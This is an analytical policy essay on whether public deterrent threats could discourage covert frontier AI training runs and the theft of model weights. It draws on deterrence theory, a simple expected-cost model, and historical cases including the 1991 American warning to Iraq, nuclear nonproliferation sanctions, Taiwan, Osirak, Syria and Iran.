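# Can declaratory deterrence discourage covert frontier AI training runs and theft of model weights?

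## What declaratory deterrence is and what it would have to stop

Declaratory deterrence is the attempt to prevent an act by publicly announcing that one will respond to it, without specifying how. American governments have long used such warnings to deter chemical and biological attacks. In 2025 and 2026, researchers and officials began to propose, and sometimes issue, similar warnings about acts involving artificial intelligence (AI). The two acts that matter most here are training a very large model in secret and stealing the weights of someone else's model. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights file and enough chips can run the model.

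A declared threat against covert training or weight theft has to deter someone who expects to escape notice, or at least blame. A state or company can pass off a secret training run as ordinary computing, and a thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place. An invasion, by contrast, is visible to everyone, and it is rarely hard to tell who ordered it.

### How threats deter

Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation, defines deterrence in *Understanding Deterrence* as discouraging or restraining someone from an unwanted action. Compellence tries to force someone to do something. A warning against starting a secret training project is deterrence, while a demand to shut down a project already under way is compellence, made after the target has committed money and prestige to the project.

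Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it likely to fail or to bring no gain, as when an AI company guards its weights so well that thieves expect to fail. Deterrence by punishment threatens a penalty, such as sanctions against the thief's country, even if the act succeeds. According to Mazarr, most of the classic studies rate denial as more reliable. An aggressor can see defences that are already in place, but may doubt that the defender will carry out a punishment that is also risky for the defender. Declaratory deterrence relies mainly on punishment, so its threats are open to the same doubt.

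Credibility is how likely the target thinks it is that the defender will carry out the threat. It depends on what the target believes about the defender's capability and will, and either belief can be wrong. McCallion (2025), in *Grand strategy*, illustrates the two doubts with a gunman who might be told that he lacks the guts or that he can't shoot straight. Some threats are easy to believe. Thomas Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, notes that when Churchill promised to fight on the beaches, nobody supposed he had sat up recalculating whether it was the right policy. Declaring war on Germany over Poland, however, was a policy decision, and a government must work to keep threats of that sort from sounding like a bluff. A threat over a foreign training project looks more like the Poland case, since the harm lies in the future and people disagree about how large it would be.

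A threat also needs a red line, the act or threshold that will trigger the response. Altman and Miller (2017), in *Red lines in nuclear nonproliferation*, point out that a state opposed to the spread of nuclear weapons can draw its line at enriching uranium, building a weapon or testing one, and they ask how a determined government could exploit the weaknesses in each line. Red lines for AI have similar weaknesses. A line set at a certain amount of computation encourages projects just below it, and one set at the theft of weights does not cover distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs and so copying some of its abilities without taking the weights.

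The last ingredient is assurance, the implied promise in any threat that the defender will not punish an actor who complies. In the standard example, which McCallion takes from Schelling, "One more step and I'll shoot" deters only if the listener believes that stopping will save him. If he expects to be shot either way, he has no reason to stop and may try to seize the gun. Mazarr observes that deterrent threats can lose their force in this way once the target sees them as part of a general policy of hostility.

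### Why leave the answer open?

A government can be vague about what it forbids or about how it will respond. At its best, declaratory deterrence keeps the red line clear and leaves only the response vague. American officials have called vagueness about the response "calculated ambiguity." Defense Secretary William Cohen said in 1998 that its purpose was to keep adversaries "unsure of what our response would be." Sagan (2000) quotes the remark while arguing against the policy in *Why the United States Should Not Use Nuclear Threats to Deter Biological...*.

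The most obvious reason to keep a deterrent threat vague is that it leaves the government free to choose its response. Nobody can foresee every way a rival might steal or sabotage an AI system, and a fixed schedule of penalties would bind the government even in cases where those penalties do not fit. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes a detailed, largely classified internal policy and a short public declaration that is deliberately less specific.

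A vague threat also doesn't limit the penalty the target might fear. If the penalty is published, an actor who can bear it may decide to accept it. A War on the Rocks article defending American nuclear policy describes the effect of vagueness as a double gamble. The attacker must bet that the United States will not reply with nuclear weapons, and also that the attack will achieve its aims against a conventional reply.

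Deterrent threats also burden the states that make them. A state that threatens a particular response has to plan and prepare for it, and may create tension with rivals who never intended to attack, as Mazarr notes. It may also become obliged to act when it would rather not. Sagan calls this last danger the commitment trap and argues that even ambiguous nuclear threats create it, because a president whose warning failed would feel compelled to use nuclear weapons to protect a reputation for keeping commitments.

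Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf (2024), in *The “Commitment Trap” Revisited*, tested part of that argument on about 1,000 Americans. Participants read about an invented crisis in which North Korea used chemical weapons. Some had first read a presidential warning that explicitly threatened nuclear retaliation, others a warning that only hinted at it, and others no threat. When the president then responded without nuclear weapons, the explicit threat lowered his approval and the vague one did not. At least with this audience, a leader can back down from a vague threat without losing approval, though allies and adversaries may judge differently. This is a problem for advocates of vague threats, because a target who knows the leader can back down so easily has less reason to believe the threat.

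The main objection to leaving the response open is that it can look like a bluff. Sagan adds that once adversaries learn that one hint was empty, later leaders will feel pressure to speak more explicitly, for fear that another hint would also seem empty. Scholars dispute how much one bluff damages later threats. Mazarr reports that recent scholarship has mostly discredited the idea of a single national reputation that rises and falls with every crisis. Leaders tend to judge whether a particular defender would act in a particular case, though recent dealings with the same adversary can influence that judgment. Firmness over missiles or territory may therefore give a rival little evidence of how Washington or Beijing would respond to the theft of model weights.

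The other objection is that the target may misjudge where the line is or the consequences of crossing it. Mazarr holds that a defender should be as clear as it can about both, and cites Korea in 1950 and Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990. In both cases the United States refused to be clear, and highly motivated aggressors persuaded themselves that they could get away with a quick seizure. These cases do not count fully against declaratory deterrence, because Washington had left in doubt whether it would respond decisively at all. But a government that badly wants something will interpret any ambiguity in a threat in its own favour, and "we will respond" is ambiguous because the response could be just a diplomatic note.

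### Months of computing, or one copied file

A frontier training run is the computation that produces an AI model among the most capable of its time. Many thousands of specialised chips process an enormous body of text and other data. After each batch, the training program slightly adjusts the model's weights to improve its predictions, and this continues until the developer ends the run.

A frontier training run takes months and a lot of electricity. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took 90 to 100 days to train (Lee 2025, *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*). The research group Epoch AI finds that the time leading developers spend on a run has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and sees economic reasons not to go much beyond nine months. *Frontier training power draw* (Poleg) uses Epoch AI's data to estimate that the largest single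 run draws over 100 megawatts, roughly the demand of a small city. Epoch AI estimates that the Anthropic-Amazon data centre at New Carlisle has 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity, computing power equal to about 700,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and capital costs of $35 billion.

A covert training run is a frontier run whose existence, size or purpose the developer hides from those who would object. A building like that is hard to hide, but a developer can hide a run's size and purpose inside a building that everyone knows about. On these figures, a run of 100 megawatts would need less than a tenth of the power capacity at New Carlisle. Runs that cross older thresholds are even easier to hide. Lee calculates that one Microsoft data centre in Atlanta could do 23 runs the size of GPT-4's in a month, so one such run would use about 4 percent of its monthly capacity. If a red line is set at a fixed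 amount of computation, detecting a run that crosses it is likely to become harder each year as ordinary data centres grow.

Deciding when a run has begun is also complicated. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, explain that the final run that yields a named model is the last step of a long process. Companies first spend computing power on experiments at various scales, on generating synthetic data and on models they never release. This gives an outside observer more months in which to notice something, but much of what the observer notices will look like ordinary research.

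A government can stop a training run before it ends by cutting the power, seizing or disabling the chips, or persuading the developer to give up. Interrupting a run delays the finished model but may not prevent it, because developers save copies of the partly trained weights during training and could resume from one later.

Theft offers no such interval. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. An intruder may prepare for months, but the harm occurs when the weights are copied. Copying leaves the owner's file unchanged, so the owner may not notice for a long time, or ever. If the owner does notice, no court order or sanction can reliably undo the theft, because a thief who surrenders one copy may have kept another. The thief also avoids most of the expense of developing the model. Gekker and colleagues value the research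 behind frontier weights in the billions of dollars, and the thief needs only enough chips to run the model.

### When the threat outweighs the gain

Deterrence theory has a simple arithmetic. Geerken and Gove, in *Deterrence*, describe a system of deterrence as a means of informing a potential offender that the authorities will probably detect the crime, that punishment will probably follow, and that the punishment will more than offset the gain. Wikipedia's article *Deterrence theory* gives the version common in writing on states: the cost of the threatened response, multiplied by the chance that it comes, must exceed the benefit of the act, multiplied by the chance that the act succeeds. Denial works on the chance of success. To see what punishment can do about a hidden act, suppose that the act will succeed and split the chance of a response into its steps. Punishment then deters the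 actor when

G < d × a × r × C

Here G is the gain the actor expects, and d is the chance of detection, that the defender notices the act during or after it. Given detection, a is the chance of attribution, that the defender establishes who did it. Given both, r is the chance that the defender responds, and C is the loss the response would cause the actor. All five are the actor's own estimates, since a threat works only through what its target believes.

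Suppose, for illustration, that the gain G is 10, the penalty C is 40, and the actor puts the chance of detection at 0.8, of attribution at 0.7 and of a response at 0.5. The expected punishment is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 40 = 11.2, which exceeds the gain, so the threat deters. If the chance of detection falls to 0.4, the expected punishment falls to 5.6 and the threat no longer deters, even though the defender's resolve and the penalty are unchanged.

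A declaration can raise only r and C, by persuading the actor that a response is more likely or would hurt more. To raise d, the defender needs verification, meaning agreed or unilateral ways of checking that an actor is keeping to a limit, such as inspections or records of where chips have gone. To raise a, it needs evidence about the culprit. A government can tell the world how much it can see, but this will not persuade for long unless the claim is true.

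With detection at 0.4, a declaration would have to raise the perceived chance of a response (r) from 0.5 to about 0.9, or the cost (C) from 40 to more than 71, to make the threat effective again. With detection at 0.3, even a certain response would yield only 8.4, so the defender would have to threaten something worse. But raising C tends to lower r, because the actor will be more likely to doubt that anyone would carry out so severe a response over a training run. If doubling C halves r, the defender has gained nothing. If G is larger than C, no probability of response is high enough to deter the actor. A government that believes a rival is about to gain a decisive lead in AI might think its own G exceeds C.

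In the formula, doubling d has the same effect as doubling C, but people may not weigh the two equally. Tyler (2024) finds that the perceived certainty of punishment is the most important factor in whether punishment deters crime. That evidence concerns individuals, and a ministry or a company may calculate differently, but it gives some reason to expect more from better detection than from harsher threats.

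A defender may be confident about who carried out an operation without being able to prove it to others. Gekker and colleagues write that the United States generally identifies the source of major cyber operations but finds it harder to produce publicly credible proof. A weak public case does not change *a*, but it reduces *r*, because a government that cannot show its evidence will hesitate more, and *C*, because fewer allies will join in sanctions. Whoever detects a secret training run will usually be close to identifying the developer, because a data centre has an address and an owner, unless the developer has rented the chips through intermediaries.

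The calculation should also include assurance, the actor's confidence that it won't be punished if it complies. In the earlier case where the threat worked, the expected punishment was 11.2 and the gain was 10. If the actor sees a one-in-twenty chance of suffering the same loss of 40 even when it complies, because the defender might accuse it wrongly or is simply hostile, then restraint has an expected loss of 2. The act adds only 9.2 to that loss, which is less than the gain of 10, so the threat no longer deters.

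Timing separates the secret run from the theft. If the response comes after the actor has secured the gain, only punishment is left. If it comes in time to stop the act, the actor bears the cost and loses the gain too, and the condition for deterrence becomes

G < d × a × r × (C + G)

With the same invented numbers and a 0.6 probability of detection, the right-hand side is 8.4 for a theft, which the response can only punish, and 10.5 for a run that the response would stop. The same threat therefore deters the run but not the theft.

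The advantage lasts only as long as the run does. A defender has to notice the project, identify who is behind it, agree on a response and carry it out before training ends. If that takes four months and the run takes three, the developer will already have a finished set of weights, which it can copy and move like any other file, and the defender will only be able to punish the developer.

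## The 1991 American warning to Iraq

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. By January 1991 an American-led coalition had an army in Saudi Arabia ready to drive the Iraqis out, and the United Nations had given Iraq until 15 January to leave. On 9 January the American secretary of state, James Baker, met the Iraqi foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, in Geneva and presented a letter from President George H. W. Bush to Saddam Hussein.

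Most of the letter demanded that Iraq withdraw, which is compellence, but one paragraph was declaratory deterrence. In it, Bush warned Saddam against using chemical or biological weapons or destroying Kuwait's oil fields, and wrote that he would hold Saddam responsible for any terrorism against the coalition. If Saddam ordered such acts, Bush wrote, Americans would demand "the strongest possible response" and Iraq would pay "a terrible price," which he did not specify.

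Iraq used no chemical or biological weapons in the war that followed, but it set fire to the Kuwaiti oil fields, and Saddam ordered terrorist attacks on American targets. American officials have mostly remembered that Iraq did not use those weapons. Sagan reports that officers at U.S. Strategic Command cited this in 1995 as a reason to keep plans for nuclear retaliation against chemical or biological attack.

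### The letter and the bluff

Aziz refused to take the letter to Baghdad. According to the Institute for Palestine Studies, he said its language was not proper for world leaders. Bush told reporters that Iraq's ambassador in Washington had also refused it (*The President's News Conference on the Persian Gulf Crisis*, The American Presidency Project, 1991). The White House published the text three days later, in *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on President Bush's Letter* (1991), because news agencies had already printed large parts of an earlier version. Buch and Sagan (2013), in *Why Saddam never used chemical arms*, think it unclear whether Saddam ever read the letter.

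Aziz did hear Baker's own warning. Baker told him that if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons, Americans would demand vengeance and the coalition would aim to eliminate the Iraqi regime as well as free Kuwait. Aziz complained afterwards that the substance of the talks was "full of threats." The Iraqi minutes of the meeting closely match Baker's account. Baker did not mention nuclear weapons, but he later wrote that he had deliberately left the impression that the United States might respond with them.

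That impression was false. Bush and his advisers had discussed the question at Camp David on 24 December. In the memoir he wrote with his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, Bush recalls rejecting nuclear retaliation even for a chemical or biological attack. He and his advisers left the matter ambiguous in public because they saw no point in weakening any deterrent effect the ambiguity might have. Baker recalls that Bush thought threatening the regime itself would be the best deterrent.

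Other officials found it hard to stay vague. Norman Schwarzkopf, the American commander in the Gulf, had secretly proposed telling Baghdad outright that the United States would answer chemical weapons with nuclear ones. On 30 January he told reporters that the rules of the campaign would probably change if Saddam used weapons of mass destruction. Walter Boomer, who commanded the Marines, promised "something worse, something terrible," and later admitted he had made it up. Vice President Dan Quayle erred toward reassurance, saying he could not imagine Bush choosing nuclear weapons, but then added that no option was ever ruled out.

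### Why the oil fields burned

Part of the explanation is that Baker had reserved the most serious threat, ending the regime, for the use of chemical or biological weapons. For terrorism and the destruction of oil fields, Saddam faced only the letter's general warning. He could also more easily believe that the United States would overthrow his government for gassing American soldiers than for burning wells.

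The warning also offered little assurance. Elsewhere in the letter, Bush told Saddam that he would lose more than Kuwait if he did not withdraw, and that the future of Iraq was at issue. Saddam did not withdraw, and the coalition began bombing on 17 January. When Iraqi troops lit the wells in the last days of the war, Iraq was already suffering most of the punishment the coalition was willing to inflict, and the main penalty left was a march on Baghdad.

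Burning Kuwait's oil wells and using chemical weapons also differed in what Iraq would lose by waiting. Iraq's army was about to be driven from Kuwait and would soon lose the chance to burn the wells. Saddam gave up little by holding back his chemical warheads, because warheads stored in Iraq could still deter a later invasion.

Saddam may also have expected less from using chemical weapons. Schneider (2009), in *Deterrence and Saddam Hussein*, points out that American forces had spent the Cold War preparing for Soviet chemical attacks, and had better training and protective equipment than most of the Iraqi army. Schneider thinks this may have mattered as much as the implied nuclear threat. If so, denial partly explains the restraint that officials credit to the threat of punishment, and the lack of comparable protection for the oil wells may help explain why Iraq burned them.

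In *Um Al-Ma'arik (The Mother of All Battles)*, a study based on Iraqi records that American forces captured after 2003, Woods (2008) describes preparations for commando and terrorist operations, some of which included suicide missions. The operations had no effect on the outcome of the campaign, and Woods cannot determine how much of this was due to deterrence, outside interference or Iraqi incompetence. The warning did not, however, stop Saddam from ordering attacks.

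### What Saddam believed

Several senior Iraqis later said that the American warning had worked. Wafic al-Samarrai, a former head of military intelligence, recalled telling Saddam that the Americans would answer a chemical attack with nuclear weapons. In 1995, after United Nations inspectors forced Iraq to admit that it had built biological warheads for its missiles, Aziz and other officials said that Iraq had not used them for fear of nuclear retaliation.

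Sagan distrusts this testimony because by then Saddam had reason to present himself abroad as the victim of nuclear threats. At home, as one Arab diplomat remarked, claiming to have spared the people a nuclear holocaust sounded better than admitting that the leaders had feared for themselves. Sagan adds that the same letter had failed to prevent two of the three acts it warned against.

The captured records allow a better test. In a taped conversation from January 1991, Saddam told Hussein Kamel, his son-in-law and the head of his weapons programmes, that he wanted chemical and biological warheads ready by the 15th. He named Riyadh, Jeddah and every Israeli city as targets, and said the warheads were to be used "only in case we are obliged and there is a great necessity." Buch and Sagan place the conversation days after the Geneva meeting and treat it as evidence that Baker had made little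 impression. But Woods dates it only to early January, and if it came before the Geneva meeting, it can't be evidence of how Saddam reacted to the warning.

The orders to the missile force are easier to date. On 8 January, the day before the Geneva meeting, its commander received orders to have the "special weapons," the Iraqi term for chemical and biological munitions, ready to fire on a specific order or after a massive strike on Iraq. On 12 January Saddam told him that Iraq would first respond to a coalition attack with conventional weapons. Baker's warning may have influenced the second instruction, but the first suggests that Saddam was already holding the special weapons in reserve.

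At an event summarised in The Washington Institute's *Captured Documents* (2010), David Palkki, then deputy director of the American archive that held many of these records, disputed the usual explanations for Iraq's restraint. The most popular is that Saddam feared nuclear retaliation, but Palkki said Saddam thought the United States might use nuclear weapons whether or not he used chemical ones. Others say Saddam feared the coalition would overthrow him, but he had believed since the late 1970s that Washington wanted to do so anyway. Another theory is that Iraq was technically unable to attack, yet Kamel had told Saddam the weapons were ready, and Iraqi missiles did reach Israel and Saudi Arabia. Palkki concluded that deterrence had succeeded through several factors rather than one policy. Golov (2013), in *Deterrence in the Gulf War*, also used captured records but found that American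 and Israeli deterrence played only a minimal role in Iraq's restraint towards Israel.

Buch and Sagan argue that Saddam was saving the weapons to deter a nuclear attack or a march on Baghdad. After his capture, he told interrogators that Iraq had not used them because its sovereignty was not threatened, and that people would have called him stupid for using them without such a threat. He also claimed not to know that Baker's threats had anything to do with chemical weapons. As a prisoner he had reasons to distort his answers, but the explanation that he was saving the weapons fits the tape and the missile orders better than the alternatives do.

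Saddam held the weapons back because he feared what the United States and Israel could do to him, but he had that fear well before Bush wrote to him. In October 1990 he told the former British prime minister Edward Heath that the Americans and British would use atomic weapons if the war went badly for them, and an Iraqi plan to evacuate Baghdad in case of a nuclear attack dates from 29 December. The warning probably added little to what he believed about American capability and ruthlessness.

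The United States did not overthrow Saddam after the oil fires. According to the Arms Control Association, Charles Duelfer, who later led the American search for Iraq's weapons, testified that Saddam believed his chemical and biological arsenal had deterred Washington from removing him. Saddam was at most partly right. The risk of a chemical or biological war is one of eight reasons Schneider lists for why Bush stopped, along with others such as the limits of the United Nations mandate and the cost of occupying Iraq.

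### The commitment trap

Even if the warning did help in 1991, Sagan thinks it was a dangerous model. He argues that before anyone makes a threat, an adversary can already estimate the defender's interests, the military drawbacks of responding, the leader's general reputation and the legitimacy of the response. The adversary also knows that leaders exaggerate in a crisis. A threat should therefore change only how much the leader's reputation would suffer from not carrying it out. Any threat that adds to deterrence also sets the commitment trap, because it works only by making the leader more likely to carry it out.

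Suppose, for illustration, that without a threat the chance of a chemical attack is 20 percent and the chance of a nuclear reply to an attack is 5 percent. The chance of nuclear use is then 1 percent. If a threat halves the chance of attack to 10 percent but raises the chance of a nuclear reply to 30 percent, the chance of nuclear use rises to 3 percent. Whether the threat is worthwhile depends on how much worse nuclear use would be than a chemical attack.

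Sagan's best example of the trap is the Cuban missile crisis. In September 1962 President Kennedy warned that "the gravest issues would arise" if the Soviet Union placed offensive missiles in Cuba. The warning was vague, and Moscow had already decided to send the missiles. When American intelligence found them in October, Kennedy told his advisers that he should have said the month before that "we don't care." He felt obliged to act because he had given the warning.

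Vague threats can also make an accident more likely. A leader who fears that a nuclear strike will kill him may authorise his officers to retaliate without him. According to Iraqi officials, a special missile unit had authority to fire if nuclear weapons destroyed Baghdad. The unit held 25 biological and 50 chemical warheads. On 28 January 1991 American bombers hit an ammunition bunker near Basra, and the explosion was so large that the Soviet and Israeli governments asked Washington whether it had been nuclear. An Iraqi officer who also suspected a nuclear strike might have had orders to fire.

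Sagan's remedy is to threaten a certain and devastating conventional response. More than twenty years later, in *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence* (2023), he still wanted to replace calculated ambiguity.

Susan Martin, who debated him in *Responding to Chemical and Biological Threats* (2001), replied that a government keeps its reputation as long as it punishes the offender, whatever weapon it uses, so a conventional response would honour an ambiguous threat. The survey experiment about North Korea supports her as far as the American public is concerned. After a vague warning had failed, participants approved of the president less when he used nuclear weapons than when he responded without them.

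Bush's conduct is also evidence against the trap. Iraq crossed two of his red lines, and he did not feel compelled to respond as strongly as he could. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because he was already fighting a war against Iraq and could treat the war as his response. His nuclear hint also concerned the one red line that Iraq did not cross. Kennedy had no war under way, so doing nothing would have been an obvious retreat. A president who had hinted at force over a foreign AI project would be closer to Kennedy's position. He might not believe that the public would forgive him for backing down, even if it would.

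A leader can escape the trap by bluffing, but revealing the bluff can make later threats less credible. Bush, Scowcroft and Baker published their accounts while Saddam was still in power, and Schneider notes that leaders in North Korea, Syria and Iran could read them too.

### A known culprit

"Deterrence requires a return address," Schneider writes, and in 1991 the United States could tell who was responsible. If nerve gas had fallen on coalition troops, they would have known within minutes and could have blamed only Iraq. Everyone could see the smoke from the oil fields, and only the Iraqi army could have set the fires. The chances of detection and attribution were close to one in both cases, so the reason Iraq burned the oil fields but did not use nerve gas must lie in what Saddam stood to gain and how he judged the likely response.

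Terrorism was the partial exception, since a bomber abroad may have no provable link to a government. Bush tried to deal with this by blaming Saddam in advance. But on the day the White House published the letter, he told reporters that Saddam would be responsible if the attacks were related to the crisis (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1991), so someone would still have had to establish the connection.

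Sagan says that even a believable threat can fail if the attacker hides its responsibility. A government might spread a disease that looks like a natural outbreak, or make an attack look like a rival's work. A thief of model weights can hope for similar confusion about who was responsible. Iraq was also hiding a nuclear weapons programme in 1991, but Bush's letter did not mention it.

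## Threats against secret nuclear weapons programmes

Iraq had been hiding its nuclear programme for about ten years when Bush left it out of his letter. Several other governments have worked on nuclear weapons in secret because they feared how the United States or Israel would respond. These programmes are the closest older parallel to a covert training run. Each was a long industrial project with large buildings and scarce equipment, so an opponent had time to find and stop it before it produced a weapon.

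A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. To get plutonium, a state runs a reactor and then chemically separates the plutonium from the spent fuel, a step called reprocessing. Enrichment raises the share of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Reactors and enrichment plants both have civilian uses, so a government can pass off much of the work as research or power generation.

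### The programmes that never began

The best evidence that threats can prevent such projects comes from *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller, 2014), by a co-author of the earlier study of nuclear red lines. The paper analyses countries around the world from 1950 to 2000, using a new data set of American sanctions over nuclear weapons, and examines South Korea and Taiwan in detail. In the 1970s Congress began passing laws that penalised countries for taking certain steps towards a bomb, chiefly by cutting off economic and military aid. Until then, a friendly government could hope that the United States would ignore its programme. Miller finds that sanctions have since failed to halt programmes already under way, but that the threat of them has deterred other states from starting. According to a Brown University profile, *Nicholas Miller*, nearly a dozen countries began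 programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since.

The threat worked on states that depended on the United States for trade, aid or protection, because they had the most to lose. This produces a selection effect that hides the threat's successes. Suppose 20 governments are tempted to build a bomb, and 15 of them depend heavily on Washington. Those 15 drop the idea. The other five go ahead, and US sanctions stop none of them. Anyone who studied only the sanctions would count five failures and no successes, although the threat had prevented three-quarters of the programmes.

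*Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019) discusses the book that Miller expanded from the study. By the book's count, sanctions succeeded in only three of 22 cases once a programme had begun, and the failures included South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea. Matthew Fuhrmann, one of the reviewers, argues that this count misses the governments that sanctions deterred from starting a programme, just as a count of speeding tickets misses the drivers who slowed down. Sanctions can still change the mind of a government that misjudged the risk of them beforehand. South Korea and Taiwan, for example, started their programmes before Congress passed sanctions legislation and did not expect to be sanctioned.

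A government that never starts a programme leaves little evidence of why, and other things changed in the same years. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, came into force in 1970, and a few years later the main exporting countries began to restrict sales of nuclear equipment. In the discussion by Saunders and colleagues, Julia Macdonald says it is hard to separate the effect of American policy from these changes. But the pattern remains when Miller accounts for which countries had joined the treaty, and it is not obvious why a treaty or an export rule would have deterred mainly the states that relied on the United States.

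Miller's finding supports public threats, but not vague ones. Congress had written the penalty into law, so a government could look up what it stood to lose. But Washington did not always apply the penalty. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, the United States needed Pakistan's help and put aside its objections to the Pakistani bomb. It has rarely faced such a choice since. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) notes that the United States has not had to sanction a partner government for pursuing nuclear weapons since India and Pakistan tested theirs in 1998.

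A country that relies on American protection would have similar reasons not to begin a covert training run. Threats to withdraw American aid or troops would not deter China, the rival that most worries US officials, because it has neither to lose.

### Taiwan's promises

Even a dependent state may cheat if it thinks it can avoid detection. *The Taiwanese Nuclear Case* (Burr, 2007) uses declassified documents to describe how the United States spent much of the 1970s trying to stop Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons. Taiwan had bought the same type of research reactor that India used to make the plutonium for its first nuclear test. In 1973 Taiwanese officials approached French and Belgian companies about a reprocessing plant. An American team visited, and the officials promised to suspend the attempt. In 1976 American officials learned that Taiwan was again talking to European firms. Henry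 Kissinger, the secretary of state, approved a formal protest, and Taiwan's foreign ministry promised to stop all activities related to reprocessing.

In January 1977 an American team returned to Taiwan with an inspector from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). They found that Taiwanese officials had apparently tried to conceal an exit from the reactor's fuel pond, through which they could have removed fuel rods for secret reprocessing. The State Department demanded that the premier, Chiang Ching-kuo, shut the reactor down, and even drafted his reply. Chiang gave in, but the next year another team found signs of a secret enrichment programme. Under still heavier pressure, he complained that Washington was treating Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate," and declared that his government had no intention of developing nuclear weapons. In 1988, soon after a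 Taiwanese colonel defected, a new dispute broke out over secret reprocessing.

American pressure stopped each project that Washington found, but it did not stop Taiwan from trying again. By 1977 the sanctions laws were in place and Taiwan was highly dependent on the United States, so the threat should have been at its strongest. Macdonald suggests two reasons why a government in this position might believe a threat and carry on anyway. Taiwan may have expected to keep its work hidden. It may also have feared that the United States would abandon it whatever it did. That fear was reasonable, because Washington was preparing to end their security treaty to establish relations with Beijing. More forceful threats would not have made detection more likely or assured Taiwan that the United States would stand by it if it complied.

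All of this pressure was private. Burr thinks the secrecy may have helped, because Chiang could give way without worrying about public opinion. A leader who gives in to a public threat does so in front of his own citizens. This matters less if he has not yet started a programme, since nobody can see him decide against one. Public declarations are therefore better suited to preventing programmes than to ending them.

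### Osirak and the Syrian reactor

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor that Iraq had bought from France. Menachem Begin, the Israeli prime minister, then announced that Israel would not allow any enemy to develop weapons of mass destruction. Iraq and Syria both later defied this warning in secret.

Scholars disagree about what the attack achieved. Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* summarises the conventional view that the strike may have prevented Iraq from having nuclear weapons by the 1991 war. The bombing can't have halted Saddam's nuclear ambitions forever, which is a bolder claim quoted by Duck of Minerva, a blog on international relations. The scale of Iraq's hidden programme surprised the United Nations inspectors who entered the country after the war, as The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees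 Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* recalls.

Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* uses new Iraqi sources to reconstruct the programme. It argues that the attack triggered a covert weapons programme where none had existed, but also forced Iraq to take a slower and more difficult technical route. The Iraqis wasted a great deal of effort, but within a decade they were close to being able to build a bomb.

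The disagreement is mostly about what Iraq would have done if Israel had left the reactor alone. If Saddam would have used it to make plutonium for weapons, the strike delayed an Iraqi bomb by several years. Reiter doubts this, partly because the reactor was poorly equipped to produce plutonium. But even on the view most favourable to Israel, the attack did not persuade Saddam to give up. It made him want a bomb more and led him to hide the work. The war he started by invading Kuwait, and the inspections that followed, stopped him.

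Syria built a nuclear reactor in the desert near the Euphrates with North Korean help. Israel did not confirm what it was until 2007, after years of construction, and bombed it that September. American officials said the following spring that it had been close to completion. Begin's warning had therefore not deterred Syria, and Israel detected the reactor barely in time. A few months later, it might have contained radioactive fuel, and bombing it would have been far more dangerous. Because Israel destroyed the reactor before it ran, Syria lost both its investment and the weapon it might have gained.

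Israel did not admit to the attack until 2018. Israeli officials have said they kept quiet so that Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, could ignore it without humiliation. Assad denied that there had been a reactor, cleared the site and did not retaliate. Here too, discretion seems to have made it easier for the target to back down.

Fuhrmann points out in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that attacks like these are relatively rare, so a government planning a secret programme may well doubt that one will come. Bombing can also force a programme underground and give the attacker a false sense of security, according to the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*.

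### Iran and "all options"

For about two decades, American presidents told Iran that "all options" were on the table if it sought a nuclear weapon. This was calculated ambiguity, but the threat was widely understood to include bombing.

The threat may have worked at first. In 2007 American intelligence agencies judged that Iran, which has always denied seeking a bomb, had halted a secret nuclear weapons programme in the autumn of 2003. They attributed the halt mainly to international scrutiny and pressure after Iran's undeclared nuclear work was exposed. The United States had also just invaded neighbouring Iraq over suspected weapons of mass destruction. Within about a year, Iran's leaders had reason to think that detection and a response were both more likely, and it is hard to tell which mattered more.

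Iran did not give up enrichment, however. After a pause, it enriched uranium at declared sites and called the work civilian. The threat was against building a weapon, so Iran could get closer to having one without triggering it. In 2015 Iran agreed to enrich to no more than 3.67 percent. Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that by June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, close to the 90 percent that a bomb requires. Radio Farda, a Persian-language broadcaster, reports that by the IAEA's standard this would be enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

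Between those dates the United States made its own assurances less credible. President Donald Trump left the 2015 agreement in 2018 and reimposed sanctions, although the evidence showed that Iran was complying. Miller's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (CNAS, 2019) treats this as part of a pattern. Iraq dismantled its weapons programmes after 1991, but the sanctions stayed and the United States still invaded. Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, gave up his programmes in 2003, and eight years later the United States backed the air campaign that overthrew him. A government that studied these cases might conclude that it would be punished whether or not it complied, and that building a bomb was safer.

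Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and on 22 June American forces struck the nuclear sites at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the programme. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, killing Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and hitting nuclear sites. The heaviest fighting ended in April, but in mid-November the war was still unresolved and negotiations over Iran's nuclear work had not begun.

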